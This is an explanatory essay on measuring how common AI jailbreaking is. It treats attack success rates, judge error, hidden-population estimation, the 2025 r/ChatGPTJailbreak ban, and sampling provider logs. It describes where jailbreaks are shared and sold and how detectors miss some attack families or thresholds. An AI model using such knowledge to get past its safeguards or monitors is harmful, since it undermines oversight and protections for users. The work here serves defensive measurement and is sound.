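# Estimating How Common AI Jailbreaking Is When Attackers Stop Posting Publicly

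## What is being counted

A jailbreak is an input designed to make an AI model provide something its safeguards would otherwise block. The companies behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini train their models to decline certain requests, such as for help with a weapon or a fraud, and many also filter users' inputs and the model's outputs. Some users try to get past these barriers for fun, others to get a particular piece of information or to cause harm. Much of what outsiders know about jailbreaking comes from publicly posted prompts, a source that shrinks as the communities that share them close or go private. It may be possible to estimate how common jailbreaking is with the methods epidemiologists use to estimate how many people in a city inject drugs, and criminologists use to estimate how many burglaries are never reported to the police.

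Researchers do not agree on what to count. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed British chatbot users and counted any attempt to overcome a system's built-in limits, including one by a user who wanted a gory scene for a book. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, went by outcome rather than intent, because intent is hard to infer from a transcript. They used software that scores text for toxicity, and counted a jailbreak as successful if both sides of the conversation scored as toxic and unsuccessful if only the user's side did. If a jailbreak has to be crafted, this rule wrongly includes users who merely swear at a chatbot and wrongly excludes those who coax out forbidden instructions in polite,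 neutral prose.

### Attempts, successes and harmful successes

An attempt is any jailbreak prompt sent to a model, whether or not it works. An attempt succeeds if the model provides something its safeguards would otherwise have blocked. A success is harmful only if the answer would actually help someone do damage.

Attempts can far outnumber successes. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) describes a red-teaming challenge, in which people deliberately attack a model to find its weaknesses. Success rates ranged from 9.4% to 17.2% across the families of attack, so counting only successes would have missed more than four in five attempts. It would also have misrepresented what people try, because the most common family, used in 51% of the dialogues, did not have the highest success rate.

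Some successful jailbreaks do no harm, partly because some test requests don't ask for anything harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reviewed a published set of 160 supposedly harmful test requests. Of the ten filed under political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly permitted. If a model answers those two, the count of successes rises even though the model has revealed nothing harmful.

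### The unit and the total

Suppose a chatbot service handles 10 million messages in a month, in 1 million conversations, from 100,000 accounts. One actor (the person or group behind one or more accounts) has 50 of those accounts and makes 5,000 jailbreak attempts, each a single message, across 1,000 conversations. Another 200 people each make one attempt from a single account. Everyone else has one account and makes no attempts.

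| Unit | Units with an attempt | Total | Share | Share without the heavy actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 5,200 | 10,000,000 | 0.052% | 0.002% |
| Conversations | 1,200 | 1,000,000 | 0.12% | 0.02% |
| Accounts | 250 | 100,000 | 0.25% | 0.20% |
| Actors | 201 | 99,951 | 0.20% | 0.20% |

All four rows describe the same month. If the provider permanently bans the heavy actor, jailbreak messages fall by 96%, but the number of jailbreaking actors falls only from 201 to 200. If the provider cannot tell that the 50 accounts belong together, it will report 250 jailbreakers, about a quarter more than the actual number.

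The published figures differ for the same reason, and any of them could be reported as the prevalence of jailbreaking. Creo and colleagues pooled 2,224,629 public conversations and labelled 73,941 of them as unsuccessful jailbreaks and 36,288 as successful, which together make up about 5% of the conversations. The pool mixes general chats with transcripts from hacking events, so it does not match any provider's traffic. Grosse and Ebert counted people instead, and found 231 who had tried to get an answer that a chatbot had refused. That is 25% of the 906 weekly chatbot users in their final sample, or 28% of the 834 whose answers to the opening question about refusals appear in the results. About 36% of the adults they screened used a chatbot weekly, so the share among all British adults is roughly 9%.

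### Prevalence, new cases and attack success rate

Prevalence is the share of a stated total (conversations, accounts or people) that involves jailbreaking in a stated period. Incidence is the number of new cases, meaning those that start within the period. If 30 of the 201 actors in the invented month had never tried before, incidence was 30. Prevalence can rise while incidence stays flat if people who start keep going for longer. The period matters as much as the total. Grosse and Ebert asked whether people had ever tried jailbreaking, so their 25% is not comparable with a monthly figure from a provider's logs.

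Attack success rate, the percentage that papers on jailbreaking most often report, measures a model's weakness to attacks that testers make, using questions that testers choose. *JailbreakEval* (2024), a toolkit for scoring attacks, gives the usual formula: the number of forbidden questions in a test set on which the attack succeeds, divided by the total number of questions in the set. The rate doesn't measure how often anyone attacks the model.

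The attack success rate is usually the share of *goals* that testers reach, not the share of attacks that succeed, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, and testers may make many attempts at each goal. In one comparison they examined, one method had 392 responses per goal in which to find a success and the other had one. If each response independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success rises from 1% with one response to 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%, with 392, even though the model is no weaker.

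Estimating the number of successful jailbreaks in real traffic requires knowing what share of the traffic is hostile, as well as how weak the model is. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses one probability that an incoming prompt is harmful and another that a harmful prompt succeeds. Multiplying them gives the expected share of all prompts that are successful attacks. In a hypothetical example, 0.1% of messages to one service are attempts and half of them work, while 1% of messages to another are attempts and 5% of them work. Both services see 5 successes per 10,000 messages, though attempts are ten times as common on the second.

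### Judges disagree about success

Few research teams can read thousands of responses by hand, so most use a program called a judge, often a language model, to label each response a success or a failure. Judges' criteria vary. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists seven well-known jailbreak studies whose tests of success include the absence of refusal phrases, a direct reply to the question, a high harmfulness score, and a breach of Meta's or OpenAI's policy.

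The scoring method can decide the result. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three small models and scored the responses in three ways. For one attack, 144 of 150 cases succeeded under keyword matching, which checks only that a response contains no stock refusal. The count fell to 94 under a trained classifier and to 4 under a language model instructed to score how specific and convincing each answer was. When the researchers read one tested model's 50 responses, they found that 31 merely restated the request. The scoring methods do not rank consistently from lenient to strict, since for another attack the classifier found no successes and the language model found 56.

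Human labels give a firmer reference point. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran six judges on the same labelled responses. One of the two datasets holds 330 responses, 73 of which the annotators labelled as successes. The judge from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, agreed with the annotators 85.5% of the time. Working back from Mu's percentages, it counted 85 responses as successes, of which 55 were real. Its total is fairly close to the annotators' because errors in the two directions partly offset each other, but 48 individual labels were wrong. The best judge, JADES, reached 95.2%. Huang and colleagues had measured 97.27% for their own judge on this dataset, but in Mu's test, which used a different underlying model, it did no better than JADES. A judge's accuracy evidently varies with the setup, so a published figure may not apply to a new study.

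A judge that agrees with human annotators may still not measure harm. Mu found that two other common judges, HarmBench and StrongReject, performed well. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) audited labels from both by hand in *Beyond AUROC* and concluded that the labels did not reliably track actionable harm. Both findings can be true, because a response can answer a forbidden question without giving anyone something they could act on.

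Chouldechova and colleagues give the arithmetic of the distortion. Write α for the true success rate, t for the share of real successes that the judge passes, and f for the share of failures that it passes by mistake. The rate one should expect to measure is then

tα + f(1 − α).

In their example, two systems have the same true rate, 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. For the first system, the judge counts 76% of successful jailbreaks (t) and 16% of failed ones (f) as successes, so the measured rate is 46%. For the second, t is 90% and f is 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The second system looks less safe only because the judge makes different errors on it. Any count of successes in real traffic has the same problem, though an analyst who knows the error rates can correct for part of it.

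### Terms for errors and for what nobody sees

The statistical terms come from medicine, criminology and survey work. The first three examples below use the JailbreakBench judge and its 330 responses, and treat the judge as a detector of successful jailbreaks.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | The share of real jailbreaks that a detector flags | The judge passed 55 of the 73 real successes, or 75% |
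| Specificity | The share of harmless conversations that a detector leaves unflagged | It rejected 227 of the 257 failures, or 88% |
| Precision | The share of flagged conversations that are real jailbreaks | Of the 85 responses it passed, 55 were real successes, or 65% |
| Hidden population | A group with no membership list, whose members have reason to conceal that they belong | People who inject drugs in a given city |
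| Dark figure | Criminologists' name for offences that never enter official records | Burglaries that the victims never report |
| Coverage gap | The actors who have no chance at all of appearing in a given source | Someone who runs a downloaded model at home, as far as a chatbot company's logs go |

Precision depends on how common jailbreaks are as well as on the detector. If the invented service used a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the detector would flag 1,080 of the 1,200 conversations that contain an attempt and 9,988 of the 998,800 that do not, so only about one flag in ten would be correct. On a test set made up half of jailbreaks, the same detector would have a precision of 99%. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) reports a similar drop in detecting hidden intentions in language models, where precision fell sharply once only 5% of cases were real.

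A detector's specificity can also change when the prompts come from a different source. Tehabsim and colleagues set detectors to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated collection, then ran them on harmless prompts from real users. One detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of these, depending on the model it was guarding. A provider that assumed the laboratory specificity of 95% would count many innocent conversations as jailbreaks.

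A better detector may find attempts that a provider logged without flagging (the dark figure), but it can't find attempts that never passed through the provider's machines (the coverage gap), so the two problems need different remedies.

### The assumption that links the seen to the unseen

Cheng, Eck and Crawford (2019), in *Estimating the size of a hidden finite set*, call a set hidden if nobody can list its members directly or find its size by a simple query. Their review covers methods for counting drug users, trafficking victims, wildlife and war casualties. In a wartime example of such methods, a unit at the American embassy in London tried in 1943 to estimate German military capacity from the serial numbers on captured equipment. If the numbers run from 1 upward without gaps and every tank is equally likely to be captured, a good estimate of the total is m(n + 1)/n − 1, where n is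 the number of captured tanks and m is the highest serial number among them. Four tanks with a highest number of 60 give an estimate of 74. This estimate depends on the assumptions as well as the observations. If the factory had skipped numbers, the same four tanks would still have given 74, but the estimate would have been wrong.

Every method for counting jailbreakers needs an assumption about how likely they are to be seen. The simplest method divides the number of actors seen by the chance that an actor gets seen, and *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) describes the task as essentially one of estimating that chance. Suppose a provider has confirmed 300 jailbreaking actors. The total is 600 if it catches half of all such actors and 30,000 if it catches one in a hundred, and the confirmed cases alone don't show which is right.

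Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) show in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* that models with different assumptions about unseen cases can fit the observed data identically and still give arbitrarily different totals. More data of the same kind therefore can't settle which total is right, and a good fit doesn't justify an estimate. The assumption needs support from knowledge of how cases come to light, and Aleshin-Guendel et al. advise giving no estimate when no assumption is defensible. An estimate of jailbreaking that assumes uncaught actors resemble caught ones will probably be too low, because careful actors are harder to catch.

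No published estimate of hidden jailbreaking seems to use these methods. Searches of research preprints found none, although a company report or news story could contain one. Grosse and Ebert wrote that earlier studies had tried to understand jailbreaking behaviour without measuring how common it was among ordinary users. Their figure of 25% of weekly users and Creo and colleagues' figure of 5% of pooled conversations are the nearest substitutes, but neither adjusts for the people or conversations that its source missed.

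## What public posts showed, and what they stopped showing

The earliest evidence about jailbreaking outside laboratories came from prompts that people posted online. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023, and identified 1,405 as jailbreaks. The prompts came from 14 sources across Reddit, Discord, websites that collect prompts, and existing datasets.

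The team ranked subreddits by how many posts mentioned ChatGPT, checked the top 20 by hand and kept the three whose users labelled their prompts. It also searched a public directory of Discord servers for "ChatGPT", checked the 20 largest results and kept the six that had channels for collecting prompts. For most sources, a prompt counted as a jailbreak if users had tagged it as one. Three people then independently labelled samples of jailbreak and ordinary prompts, and they agreed almost perfectly.

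This procedure counts posted prompts, so it doesn't measure how many people attempted jailbreaks or how often. In spring 2023 the subreddit r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members, and its 456 posts yielded 73 jailbreak prompts. Even if a different member posted each prompt, only about one member in 185 had contributed one. The rest may have used the prompts every day or never. The team also recorded which accounts posted jailbreaks, but that record omits people who only copied prompts.

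Archives of posts also have gaps. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) analyses 137,154 posts by 89,346 users of the largest ChatGPT subreddit, and calls these users "a highly-imperfect proxy" for everyone who uses ChatGPT. It leaves out deleted and removed posts, so if moderators take down jailbreak prompts, an archive like this will contain fewer of them than people posted.

### Two versions of one study

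In August 2023, Shen and colleagues released the first version of their study, which covered 666 jailbreak prompts collected up to early May: 295 from Discord, 205 from Reddit, 164 from websites and 2 from datasets. They concluded that sharing was moving from public platforms to private ones such as Discord, and warned that watching public platforms might no longer be enough. The later version, with data up to December, found a shift to prompt-collection websites instead, which supplied more than 75% of the jailbreak prompts from September 2023.

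The first conclusion rested on very little data. The team had only four usable months, January to April, because it had collected less than a week of data in each of December and May. It sorted similar prompts into families and found that three of the eight largest spread mainly on Discord, but those three families contained just 60 prompts. Prompts also appeared on websites about 20 days, on average, after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord, so a collection that stops in early May will miss many website copies of April prompts and make websites look less important than they are.

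Discord was also less private than the first version implied. People need an invitation link to join a server, but the team found all six servers it studied through a public directory. If jailbreakers had moved to unlisted servers, the study would have recorded fewer prompts on Discord. The growth it recorded on listed servers doesn't show whether activity on unlisted ones also grew.

The later figure also needs careful interpretation because it is a share of what the team collected. Suppose websites supply 25 jailbreak prompts a month and Reddit and Discord together supply 75. If the number from Reddit and Discord drops to 8, the websites' share rises from 25% to 76%, even though they still supply only 25 prompts. The people who stopped posting may have given up jailbreaking or moved somewhere the team did not look. Inferring secrecy from a trend like this requires counts for each platform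 as well as shares, and data that cover a longer period than the delays between platforms.

Comments by Discord users are better evidence of secrecy. Shen and colleagues found that some users, to avoid detection, asked others not to share certain prompts on public platforms. These prompts belonged to a family the team named "Anarchy". In the first version of their paper, this family appeared only on Discord, but the data ended about a month after its first prompt. In the later version, the family reached websites after 109 days and Reddit after 142.

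So at least some jailbreakers were deliberately hiding prompts by 2023, and a researcher who watched only public platforms would have learned of this family months late. The delay for private prompts in general could be much longer, because the calculation can't include prompts that never leave an unlisted server and so never appear in public.

### The ban on r/ChatGPTJailbreak

Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak on 18 December 2025. PiunikaWeb (2025), a technology news site, put the subreddit's membership at over 229,000, about 17 times its size in spring 2023. The ban notice cited Reddit's Rule 8, which usually covers interference with the normal use of the site. Around the same time, the social network X announced terms that forbid jailbreaking, effective 15 January 2026.

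Membership is a poor guide to the number of jailbreakers, since joining a subreddit takes one click and many members only read. But the growth suggests that public interest was rising before the ban. A chart of jailbreak posts on that subreddit would fall to zero in December 2025 whether or not its members kept jailbreaking.

Very little is known about where the subreddit's members went. PiunikaWeb wrote on the day of the ban that displaced users were filling up Discord servers and that some were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms, but it gave no source or count. A blog post, *r/ChatGPTJailbreak Banned After Rule 8 Enforcement*, also says the activity moved elsewhere but offers no evidence. Nobody seems to have published a count of the members who reappeared elsewhere.

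Such a count would need records from before and after the ban. *The Big Ban Theory* (2026) presents a dataset of online activity before and after platforms intervened to moderate it. For the jailbreak subreddit, a researcher would list the accounts that posted in the months before the ban, look for the same people in likely new venues, and compare how much they posted before and after. Matching accounts across venues is difficult because people can change their usernames.

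The answer would also depend on whether we count people or attempts. In an invented community of 1,000 jailbreakers, 100 heavy users make 50 attempts a month each and 900 light users make 2 each, for a total of 6,800. After a ban, 80 of the heavy users and 90 of the light users move to a new server and continue at the same rate. They are 17% of the people, but they make 4,180 attempts a month, or 61% of the original total. The other 830 people may have stopped, or they may be jailbreaking on their own with prompts they saved. It's impossible to tell which from the new server's records, so 17% is a minimum for the share who continued.

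### What threat researchers see in private channels

Much of the recent evidence about private channels comes from security companies, which sell protection against the threats they describe. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) note in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* that such companies generally don't publish the data behind their reports.

Several of these reports name channels without measuring them. In *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, Stevens reports that the security company Bitsight found jailbreak activity between July 2025 and July 2026 on forums, the code-sharing site GitHub, the messaging app Telegram and in direct messages. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) mentions cheap jailbreak prompts for sale through Telegram channels and bots, but its source is one forum user's remark. IT Brew's *Research on AI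 jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* covers work by the threat-intelligence firm Open Measures, which found that people discover jailbreaks on the message board 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on Telegram. If that is right, a fall in posts on one platform may reflect a change in one stage of the process rather than in jailbreaking as a whole.

Some companies publish counts, but they are hard to compare. Group-IB tracked 251 requests for jailbreaks or offers to sell them on dark-web forums by the end of September 2025, almost twice as many as in all of 2024. Flashpoint's *AI Threat Report* (2026) gives 13,629,088 Telegram posts advertising AI services in illicit communities in October 2026, compared with 10,339 posts on Reddit. Flashpoint's Telegram figure is more than 50,000 times Group-IB's, mostly because it covers all kinds of illicit AI services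 and includes every repeat of an advertisement.

Flashpoint's Telegram count had more than doubled from 6,309,872 in September. The company warns that sellers repeat their advertisements across channels, that posts don't represent individual actors, and that its search queries change over time. Busier advertising bots or a broader query could each produce an increase that large without any new jailbreakers.

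Hughes and colleagues at British universities offer a check from outside the industry. They studied 97,895 threads from cybercrime forums, dated November 2022 to December 2025. They found widespread frustration in threads after late 2024, with users complaining that working jailbreaks for the main chatbots were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. Discussion turned to jailbreaks for downloadable models, which keep working because nobody updates the downloaded copy.

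They read this as evidence that safeguards work. They accept that the most effective users may have reasons not to post, but argue that real successes would still have left more traces, because anyone who could demonstrate a reliable method would gain status and customers. This argument is more convincing for sellers than for people who want to keep using a jailbreak. If a method stops working within days of becoming known, anyone who publishes it soon loses the use of it.

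The researchers' topic counts probably understate how much people talked about AI, because the software that sorted threads by topic failed to place 43.7% of the threads on a set of boards devoted to AI. The researchers also read several thousand threads by hand, which helped them interpret the forums but could not reveal conversations that took place elsewhere.

Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes records that hackers exposed online by mistake, including their prompt histories from AI coding tools. Researchers at Cisco's Talos group, another commercial team, found simple jailbreaks in them. The records show that private jailbreaking exists, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is because they come only from hackers careless enough to expose them.

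### Four explanations for a fall in public posts

No published series seems to count jailbreak posts consistently from 2022 to 2026, so the size of any overall fall is unknown. Where posts do fall, at least four explanations are possible. People may be jailbreaking less, they may have moved to other venues, platforms may have banned the posts, or people may have less need to share. Each explanation would show up differently in other data.

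| Explanation | Attempts in providers' logs | Other venues | Further evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less activity | Fall | No matching rise | Surveys also find fewer people trying |
| Relocation | Stay about level | Former posters reappear | Unrelated accounts still use near-identical new prompts |
| Bans on posting | Stay about level at first | Little change where posting is still allowed | The fall coincides with the ban, and moderators remove more posts |
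| Less need to share | Fall if people switch to unrestricted models, otherwise stay about level | More offers of unrestricted models | Fewer accounts use the same prompt |

The explanations can overlap. Reddit's ban certainly removed posts, and it may also have caused some members to relocate and others to give up.

People may keep trying even when they fail more often, so the frustration that Hughes and colleagues found is consistent with a real decline in activity but doesn't establish one. In one large set of dated conversations, Creo and colleagues found that the toxicity of users' messages stayed roughly stable over time, while the toxicity of the models' replies dropped in June 2023 and mostly stayed lower. If toxic messages are at least a rough proxy for jailbreak attempts, people kept trying about as much as before but succeeded less often.

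Some evidence suggests that people have less need to share jailbreaks. Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude*, reports that the security company Sophos found a subscription service called Luciferus, which offers an AI model without the usual restrictions. Customers of such a service have no reason to look for a jailbreak. Many of the experienced programmers on the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied don't need one either, because they use chatbots for ordinary coding that the safeguards don't block. However, Check Point Research (2026), part of another security company, found that models people run themselves still perform worse than commercial ones, which remain the productive choice even for users with openly malicious aims. Substitutes have probably removed some, but not most, of the demand for jailbreaks of commercial models.

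A provider could use the ban on r/ChatGPTJailbreak to test these explanations, because the date of the ban is known. It could find the accounts that used prompts that had appeared on the subreddit in the weeks before 18 December 2025, then follow them for several months alongside accounts that had made jailbreak attempts with other prompts. If attempts fell equally in both groups, the ban was probably not the cause. If they fell only in the first group, the ban probably reduced activity, at least on that provider's service.

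If attempts didn't fall in either group, the provider could compare the wording of prompts across accounts. New prompts that spread quickly among unrelated accounts would suggest that people were still sharing them privately. If each prompt appeared in only one account, that would suggest people had begun to write their own. The test would miss people who opened new accounts or switched to a downloaded model, and outside researchers can't run it without access to the provider's logs.

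## Estimating prevalence from providers' logs

A provider's logs include jailbreaks that nobody posts, which makes them the most direct source for counting hidden activity on that provider's service, though they contain nothing about models that people run on their own computers. No provider can read every conversation, but it can estimate prevalence in five steps:

1. Define what counts as a jailbreak and which conversations belong in the total.
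2. Run a detector on all of those conversations.
3. Have people label a random sample of the flagged conversations and another of the unflagged ones.
4. Use the labels to correct the number of flags.
5. Report the result with an interval that reflects how few conversations people labelled.

### Defining the violation and the total

The definition of a jailbreak alone can change the count nearly threefold. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) reviewed 2,674 distinct prompts that an earlier dataset had marked as jailbreaks and kept only the 938 that were universal, meaning that a user can combine them with any harmful request. Most of the others were long role-play stories meant to produce explicit content. A provider has to decide whether such stories count before it looks at the numbers.

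Counting jailbreak attempts requires a definition, because the setting of a conversation doesn't reliably identify them. Creo and colleagues read a sample of conversations from two hacking events and from ShareGPT, a site where people shared their most unusual chats. In most of them, users were asking general knowledge questions or testing what the system could do, not attempting a jailbreak.

The total used to calculate prevalence should include only traffic that the detector examined. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on about 133 million exchanges from people who gave feedback on its models. If Anthropic included those exchanges when calculating how common bioweapon requests were, it would be treating them all as harmless without having checked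 any.

### Correcting the number of flags

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations in a month and 1,000 of them contain a jailbreak. Its detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%, so it flags 800 of the jailbreaks and 999 of the 999,000 harmless conversations. The provider sees 1,799 flags, nearly twice the true number of jailbreaks, and more than half of the flags are wrong.

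Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is with an imperfect test. Their standard correction is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it from the same relation that Chouldechova and colleagues give for a judge's measured success rate, restated here for a detector:

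flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The numerator subtracts the share of conversations that the detector would flag even if there were no jailbreaks. The denominator adjusts for the jailbreaks the detector misses. In the invented month, the calculation is (0.001799 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.000799 / 0.799 = 0.001, or 1,000 jailbreaks in a million conversations.

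The answer is correct only because it uses the correct error rates. If the specificity were 99.82%, a million conversations with no jailbreaks would produce 1,800 flags, one more than the provider saw. The table shows how the estimate from the same 1,799 flags changes with the error rates.

| Specificity | Sensitivity | Estimated jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| 99.82% | 80% | About 0 |
| 99.85% | 80% | 374 |
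| 99.90% | 80% | 1,000 |
| 99.95% | 80% | 1,625 |
| 99.90% | 60% | 1,334 |
| 99.90% | 90% | 889 |

Changing specificity by 0.13 percentage points moves the estimate from zero to 1,625, while changing sensitivity by 30 points moves it only from 889 to 1,334. When jailbreaks are rare, almost every conversation could be falsely flagged, so even a tiny false positive rate can change the estimate substantially.

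A specificity below 99.82% would give a negative number of jailbreaks. Edwards and colleagues advise analysts to discard combinations of values that give negative estimates, because no true prevalence could have produced the observed flags. The number of flags therefore limits how low the specificity can be. *Analysis of the specificity of a COVID-19 antigen test* applies this reasoning to Slovakia's mass testing programme. It assumes that every positive result was false, calculates the positive rate in each of 79 counties, and takes the lowest upper confidence limit as a ceiling on the test's false positive rate. A provider could compare countries or products in the same way, but the ceiling from one group applies to another only if the detector makes false flags equally often in both, which is doubtful for groups as different as programmers and novelists.

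Sensitivity also depends on which attacks people use. Tehabsim and colleagues used real users' prompts to set one detector's threshold so that it would flag about 5% of harmless prompts. On one model, it caught 94% of the prompts in one family of attacks and 11% in another. If attackers used the two families equally, overall sensitivity would be about 52%. If attackers shifted so that nine in ten used the second family, it would fall to about 20%, and the number of flags would drop even though nobody had stopped attacking.

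A small change in the threshold can have a similar effect. In the same test, a change that raised the share of harmless prompts flagged from 5.4% to 7.6% also raised detection of the second family from 11% to 100%. When the researchers let detectors flag only about 1% of harmless prompts, none of the four that examine a model's internal workings caught more than 42% of attacks, averaged across families.

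### Labelling the unflagged conversations

A provider can avoid relying on laboratory error rates by labelling its own traffic. The estimate is then

jailbreaks = flagged conversations × share of them that are real + unflagged conversations × share of them that are real.

The flagged conversations are easy to check. Staff could read all 1,799 and find that 800 are real jailbreaks and 999 are false flags. That is largely enough to estimate specificity, since 999 false flags among roughly 999,000 harmless conversations is a specificity of 99.9%.

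The detector missed 200 jailbreaks among the 998,201 conversations it didn't flag, or about one in 5,000, but the provider doesn't know that number. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged conversations would contain no jailbreaks about 82% of the time. A sample of 10,000 would contain two on average. If it contained exactly two, the provider would estimate 200 missed jailbreaks, with a 95% interval of about 24 to 721, and 1,000 jailbreaks in total, with an interval of 824 to 1,521. At two minutes per conversation, reading all the flagged conversations takes about 60 hours, and reading the sample of 10,000 takes 333.

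The unflagged sample takes the most work to review because almost all of its conversations are harmless, but it's the part that can reveal jailbreaks the detector doesn't recognise. A provider that skips it has 800 confirmed cases but doesn't know how many the detector missed. Planting known attacks in the traffic takes less work and also measures the detector's sensitivity, but only to the kinds of attack that somebody thought to plant.

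*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) provides an extreme example from outside security, an automated check on a chatbot that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In a batch of 100 test conversations, the check flagged none, while human reviewers found 23 distinct defects. With no flags, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives zero if specificity is perfect and a negative number otherwise, whatever the sensitivity, so the defects could be found only by reading the unflagged conversations.

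The check failed partly because it responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules, and was not connected to the language model that scored the conversations for quality. That model flagged suspected bugs in its notes on 125 of 220 conversations, but none of those notes triggered the check. A provider that counts only blocked requests could similarly miss many conversations that its detector scored as suspicious but did not block.

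Labellers make mistakes too, and these matter most in the unflagged sample. If they wrongly label one harmless conversation in 1,000 as a jailbreak, a sample of 10,000 will yield about ten false cases alongside the two real ones, and the estimate of missed jailbreaks will rise from 200 to about 1,200. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about the image-sharing site Pinterest, where a language model labels the content. If 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the labeller has a false positive rate of 0.1%, about half of the violations it reports are false.

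Having several people check each apparent jailbreak in the unflagged sample would remove most of these errors, and it would take little work because there are so few to check. It wouldn't help with jailbreaks that every reviewer mistakes for ordinary conversation. If private groups use unfamiliar methods, reviewers will probably miss some of their jailbreaks, and the estimate will be too low. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* covers the equivalent problem in medicine, where no test is reliable enough to serve as the truth.

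### Choosing which conversations to read

Most detectors give each conversation a score and flag those above a threshold. A provider can use the scores to sample more heavily where missed jailbreaks are likely. One way to do this is stratified sampling, in which the provider divides the conversations into bands by score and samples each band at its own rate.

Suppose 150 of the 200 missed jailbreaks are among the 20,000 unflagged conversations with the highest scores, and the other 50 are among the remaining 978,201. A simple random sample of 10,000 estimates the number missed with a standard error of about 141. If reviewers instead read 2,000 conversations from the high-scoring band and 8,000 from the rest, the standard error falls to about 86. A simple random sample would need about 27,000 conversations to reach the same standard error.

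The provider has to weight the results to reflect the different sampling rates. Each jailbreak found in the high-scoring band represents 10 conversations, because reviewers read one in ten, and each one found in the low-scoring band represents about 122. Without the weights, the estimate would be far too high, because reviewers read a larger share of the conversations in the band where jailbreaks were more common.

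Dobi and colleagues use a more flexible version at Pinterest, where prevalence means the share of views that went to rule-breaking content. They give each item its own chance of selection, based on its views and risk score, instead of dividing content into bands. They weight each result by one divided by that chance. A small constant in the formula gives even the lowest-scoring items some chance of selection. Across three policy areas, violations were 6 to 11 times as common in samples that used the risk scores as in samples based on views alone.

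Sampling can rely too heavily on the scores. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues found that moderate reliance narrowed the interval by about 46%, but extreme reliance made it 2.9 times as wide as moderate reliance did. Extreme reliance leaves very few low-scoring items in the sample, so if one of them turns out to be a violation, its very large weight can dominate the estimate.

Reading only suspicious conversations takes even less work, but it gives a minimum rather than an estimate. To clean a collection of supposedly harmless prompts, Piet and colleagues generated a response to each one and read the 1,200 prompts whose responses a filter had marked as toxic. They found 54 hidden jailbreaks, about 0.27% of the collection, but they would have missed any jailbreak that didn't produce a toxic response in their test.

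Stratified sampling also depends on the detector being at least somewhat able to pick out suspicious conversations. In the invented example, about 80% of the remaining variance comes from the low-scoring band, and a sample of 8,000 from that band would contain none of its 50 jailbreaks about two times in three. The provider shouldn't report that the band is clean just because a sample contains no jailbreaks. By a common rule, if a random sample of *n* items contains no cases, the 95% upper limit on their share is about 3/*n*, which here allows for up to 367 missed jailbreaks. If a private group has found a method that the detector scores as entirely ordinary, all of the group's conversations using it could be in this band.

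### Putting an interval around the estimate

With a million conversations, the flagged share is known almost exactly. Most of the uncertainty comes from the much smaller labelled samples that supply sensitivity and specificity. Rogan and Gladen's formula for the variance of the corrected prevalence *p* has a term for each source:

variance = [*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *a*(1 − *a*)*p*²/*m* + *b*(1 − *b*)(1 − *p*)²/*r*] / (*a* + *b* − 1)²

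Here *q* is the flagged share of *n* conversations, *a* is the sensitivity measured on *m* known jailbreaks, and *b* is the specificity measured on *r* conversations known to be harmless. When prevalence is low, *p*² is tiny, so uncertainty about sensitivity adds little to the variance in absolute terms, but uncertainty about specificity is multiplied by a number close to one.

Edwards and colleagues analyze an HIV survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive. In a separate study, the same rapid test had detected 208 of 221 infections, and 31 of 32 uninfected people had tested negative. Correcting for the test's error rates lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true prevalence could be close to zero. About 80% of the variance comes from having only 32 uninfected people in the separate study. If all 32 had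 tested negative, the corrected estimate would have been 5.7%.

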